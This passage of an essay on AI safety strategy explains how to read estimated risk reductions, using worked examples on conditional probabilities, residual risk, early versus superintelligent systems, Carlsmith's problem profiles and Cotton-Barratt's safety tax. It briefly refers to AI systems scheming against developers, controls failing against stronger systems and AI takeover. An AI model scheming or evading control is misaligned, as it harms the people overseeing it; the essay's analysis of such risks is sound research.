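The inference also does not cover far stronger systems. Shulman explicitly limited his claim that people could restrain AI to AI that is "not vastly superhuman". The controls he listed might fail against stronger systems, and Dung and Mai judged most of the alignment techniques they examined vulnerable to large or sudden gains in capability.

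These gaps can greatly reduce how much of strategy B's value strategy A captures. Suppose that, in the cases where a human team would succeed, there is a 90% chance that early AI systems have all the skills needed, a 60% chance that enough time remains before much stronger systems arrive, and a 70% chance that people can use the early systems safely. Each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions holding. A then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, of those cases. The human team keeps about 62% of its value, even though the early systems very probably have the skills needed.

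### Low marginal value and work worth doing

People sometimes hear that a strategy has low marginal value and conclude that nobody should pursue it. Andrew Critch had this problem with his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*. In one of its scenarios, companies run by AI trade with one another and depend less and less on people. Each board tells its automated chief executive to consult it less often because rival companies are moving faster. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

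In the comments, Critch argued that one more researcher could do more about this danger by studying how companies and countries might bargain with and govern one another than by working on alignment. He reasoned that large technology companies already want their systems to do what they are told. He said he would change his mind if the companies stopped trying to make that happen.

Critch complained that alignment researchers kept taking such statements to mean that nobody should work on alignment. One of them replied that telling additional researchers not to go into alignment was pretty similar to saying that. The reply is correct for a student choosing a field, who would be one of those additional researchers. But such statements aren't advice to people already in the field, and Critch said he wasn't asking anyone to leave. He had caused some of the confusion himself by writing in an earlier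 post that contributions to preference learning, a branch of alignment research, were "not particularly helpful" to humanity's survival. That sentence judged the whole branch rather than the value of additional work in it.

Some of Critch's critics understood his argument but still thought alignment was the best choice for the next technical researcher. One of them added that the difference probably mattered less to any given person than which subject interested them more.

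Shulman made a similar distinction about MIRI in the 2013 thread. He thought it had well under a 10% chance of being what saved the world, but he was still glad it existed. Most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one, but their work isn't a waste. He noted that people had spent over $100M to address an asteroid risk of around one in 100 million a year.

If that money removed the risk for a century, it bought a reduction of one in a million, equivalent to $1 trillion per percentage point. At that price, a $10M safety programme would be worth funding if it cut catastrophe risk by one in ten million. But a funder shouldn't use that price as a threshold while better options are available. With A in place, B's 1 point for $10M is far cheaper than asteroid tracking but still a worse purchase than C's 2.5 points.

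### Less risk is not safety

A reduction in risk can also sound more reassuring than it is. Together, A and B cut catastrophe risk by 9 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20%, 11% remains, or about one chance in nine. Even the funder's best portfolio, A with $10M on C, leaves 9.5%. People would not board a plane with that chance of crashing, even if every other plane were more dangerous, so a portfolio can be the best available and still leave an unacceptable risk.

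The remaining risk depends on the starting risk as well as the size of the reduction. A reduction of 9 percentage points leaves a 1% risk if the risk starts at 10%, and 31% if it starts at 40%. A funder comparing strategies may need to know only the size of the reduction, but a government deciding whether to allow a system to be built needs to know how much risk remains.

The remaining risk also depends on how many times people face the danger. Suppose each new generation of AI brings an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, and the two strategies cut it to 11% each time. Over four generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 59% to 37%. This reduction of 22 percentage points is larger than the 9 points for a single generation, but the remaining risk is also more than three times as large.

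Someone can reasonably support a plan without thinking it safe. Carlsmith quotes MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would accept a powerful AI that does one vital piece of engineering if it had a "less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people". Yudkowsky expected the alternative to be worse. Anyone who repeated his endorsement without that baseline would make the plan sound much safer than he thought it was.

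### When a result covers only early systems

An average can hide the fact that a strategy works only on some kinds of AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that early systems decide the outcome, so that humanity either suffers a catastrophe or secures its future before anyone builds a superintelligent system. A strategy that cuts the risk by 10 points in that case, and by nothing otherwise, is worth:

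0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points

A funder today should count the 6 points as a real benefit, even though the strategy does nothing directly about superintelligent systems. A company that later has to decide whether to deploy such a system should credit the strategy with zero points, because by then it will know which case it is in.

The odds matter a great deal when the alternative works only on superintelligent systems. Let that alternative cut the risk by 8 points when those systems decide the outcome, and by nothing otherwise:

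| Chance that early systems decide | Strategy for early systems | Strategy for superintelligent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 points | 3.2 points |
| 30% | 3 points | 5.6 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 7.2 points |

The two strategies are equally good when the chance is about 44%. Two people can therefore agree on what each strategy would achieve and still rank them in opposite orders, because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. More evidence about the strategies wouldn't settle that disagreement.

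Experiments on today's models can show that a safeguard works over a certain range of capability, but its value outside that range depends on a further argument. That argument may be good if the method relies on a mathematical proof that holds for any system, and is weaker if the method relies on people noticing mistakes.

### Raising the odds and guaranteeing safety

A strategy can be an excellent use of the next dollar and still fail if the alignment problem turns out to be very hard. Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in a series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He separates the "problem profile", which nobody controls, from the "competence profile", which is how well civilisation responds. The problem profile includes such facts as which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme against their developers, and how much performance developers lose by keeping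 an AI's reasoning readable. The total risk is then:

risk = sum over problem profiles of [probability of the profile × probability of failure if we face it]

Carlsmith thinks the goal should be to raise competence on the margin, wherever that does the most expected good. He suspects that a different goal, ensuring safety whatever the problem profile, is often too difficult to be the best use of extra resources.

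An invented example with three profiles shows how the two goals can come apart. Strategy X helps if the problem is of medium difficulty, and strategy Y helps if it is hard:

| Problem profile | Probability | Failure with neither | Failure with X | Failure with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 20% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| **Total risk** | | **32%** | **26%** | **28%** |

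X is better on the margin because it cuts the total risk by 6 points, while Y cuts it by 4. But X leaves a 90% chance of failure if the problem is hard, so it would be wrong to call X a solution to the alignment problem. The ranking also depends on the funder's beliefs about difficulty. If the probabilities of the easy and hard profiles were swapped, Y would cut the risk by 8 points and X would still cut it by 6.

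Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and objects that many approaches seem to have no plan for that case except to die. A funder who agrees might still fund X first, but it would be a mistake to stop thinking about the hard case because X had lowered the average risk.

Carlsmith also uses a simple model in which each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep its frontier within its safety range, which it can do by improving its safety methods, judging risk better, or holding back. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety methods are a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch for finding it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way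 is clear.

A strategy that extends the safety range to slightly superhuman systems is useful up to that level of capability, but it doesn't protect a developer that builds more capable systems. It also can't protect anyone from a less careful rival with a narrower safety range.

In Carlsmith's opening essay, solving the alignment problem means getting safe access to the main benefits of a superintelligent AI, which could be a "minimal superintelligence", one just capable enough to qualify. It doesn't require "safety at all scales", which would cover the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or "permanent safety", which would rule out losing control at any later time. It doesn't require safety for even the first few decades, so someone could solve the problem in this sense just before another company's system caused a disaster.

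### Where the need for safety may peak

Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the most demanding period for safety may come after AI has passed human ability but before it is vastly superhuman. In his post on *safety tax functions*, he defines the safety tax as the ratio of safety investment to capabilities investment needed to keep a technology safe at a given level of power.

Some safety problems are "once-and-done". For example, after builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could apply the same solution to much larger buildings. Other problems, such as computer security, are ongoing because each advance gives attackers new openings. Most are a mixture, requiring a large initial effort and a smaller continuing one.

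A simple version of such a mixture shows how the tax can rise and then fall. Suppose that weak AI systems need $3 of safety work for every $100 invested in capabilities. Once total investment in capabilities reaches $100B, AI becomes dangerous in a new way that takes an extra $20B to solve. With *C* as total investment in capabilities, in billions of dollars, the tax from then on is:

safety tax = 20 ÷ *C* + 0.03

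| Investment in capabilities | Safety tax needed |
|---|---|
| Just under $100B | 3% |
| $100B | 23% |
| $1,000B | 5% |
| $10,000B | 3.2% |

A company that always spent 10% would be safe below $100B, unsafe from there to about $286B, and safe again above that if it survived. It couldn't infer from its good record with weak systems that it would be safe in the dangerous range. The later part of the curve wouldn't make the strategy any safer, since the company would have to get through the peak to reach it.

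Cotton-Barratt places the peak for AI in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He gives this as the conclusion of a sequel; the post is mainly about the framework, which is not evidence for it on its own. If a problem kept getting harder, its curve would never come down. He also warns that safety is a matter of degree, because more investment can always lower the risk further, and that nobody may know how much is enough.

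If he is right about the peak, a strategy can be very valuable without working on the most powerful AI imaginable, but it must work on systems that are already better than people. Research shown to help only with systems at or below human level would fall just short of the range where help is needed most.

### The case for counting only superintelligence

Many people would give much less weight to early systems. MIRI's *The Problem* says the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. If that is the danger, a method that makes weaker systems behave better matters only if it also helps with the more capable systems that follow, which may arrive soon after.

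Furcas argued in 2013 that people get only one attempt at a superintelligent system, so being 80% of the way to a solution is worth nothing if everyone dies first. Wei Dai also believed that making superintelligent AI safe meant solving deep problems in philosophy, and that no series of small improvements to the controls on earlier systems would solve them. On this view, a strategy that cuts the risk from early systems by 10 points may be a distraction, because it makes people feel they are making progress on a problem they haven't started.

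The view is strongest if AI improves very quickly. One comment on MIRI's statement argued that three years of work with near-human systems would make it much harder to judge whether a takeover was likely. Systems that can do some safety research without being superintelligent have existed since at least 2026, so there is some interval before superintelligence. Nobody knows how long it will last or whether systems will become good enough at the hard parts of safety research during it.

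The main reply is that early systems affect what happens later. Carlsmith puts special weight on what he calls "transition benefits", the help that well-directed AI could give in handling the arrival of still more advanced AI. Such a system could work on the safety of the next generation, help governments and companies coordinate, and warn people if it couldn't find a safe way to continue. He sees a case for aiming first at systems that aren't fully superintelligent but could do these things.

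To add this indirect benefit to the earlier example, suppose the strategy for early systems raises the chance of having trustworthy ones by 30 percentage points. Suppose trustworthy early systems then have a 25% chance of working out how to align superintelligent AI, which would cut the remaining risk by 20 points. When superintelligent systems decide the outcome, the strategy is worth 0.3 × 0.25 × 20, or 1.5 points, instead of zero. With a 60% chance that early systems decide, its total value rises from 6 points to 6.6. With a 10% chance, it rises from 1 point to 2.35, and most of that value is indirect.

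Someone who shares Wei Dai's doubts would replace the 25% with a number close to zero, and the benefit would almost vanish. So the reply doesn't refute the opposing view, but it does show that defending that view requires arguing that early systems will help little with later ones, not just that later ones are more dangerous.

Carlsmith also argues that if the first superintelligent systems try their hardest and can't find a safe way to build stronger ones, people wouldn't have done better on their own. This is another case of strategy-swallowing, with the same limits. It is a good reason for people not to spend much time now on the most distant systems, but it doesn't show that anyone will solve the problem, or that people will stop building stronger systems if nobody can.

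MIRI's leaders also rely on an intermediate stage, though a different one. In a 2024 strategy statement that Carlsmith quotes, they say humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would prefer to halt AI development, find ways to make people more intelligent, and have those people work on alignment. So MIRI values steps that don't act on a superintelligent system directly, but it objects to trusting AI with them. Carlsmith replies that enhanced people might not be safe either if they could take over, since having human motives doesn't guarantee that they wouldn't seek power.

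### How to state a comparison

Most of these misreadings become much harder if the comparison includes its conditions. "B cuts catastrophe risk by 1 point" leaves them all out. A safer form of words is:

*Compared with [baseline], and assuming [what happens to the other strategy], this work lowers the probability that [range of AI systems] cause a catastrophe during [period] from [x]% to [y]%.*

For the funder's second programme, with a starting risk of 20%, that might become: "If A goes ahead, the probability that AI systems up to moderately superhuman ability cause a catastrophe in the next ten years is 12% if nobody funds B and 11% if someone does."

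Giving both percentages prevents anyone from mistaking a small improvement for safety. The other conditions matter because the result can change completely if one of them does:

| What changes | Risk without the grant | Risk with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 11% |
| A doesn't go ahead | 20% | 15% |
| Another foundation would fund an equally good version of B | 11% | 11% |
| The period is five years, with the danger spread evenly | about 6% | about 5.5% |
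| The systems are vastly superhuman | unknown | unknown |

If nobody has studied B's effect on vastly superhuman systems, the funder should write "unknown". Writing "no effect" would be a claim that B can't help with these systems, either directly or through earlier systems, and that claim needs evidence too.
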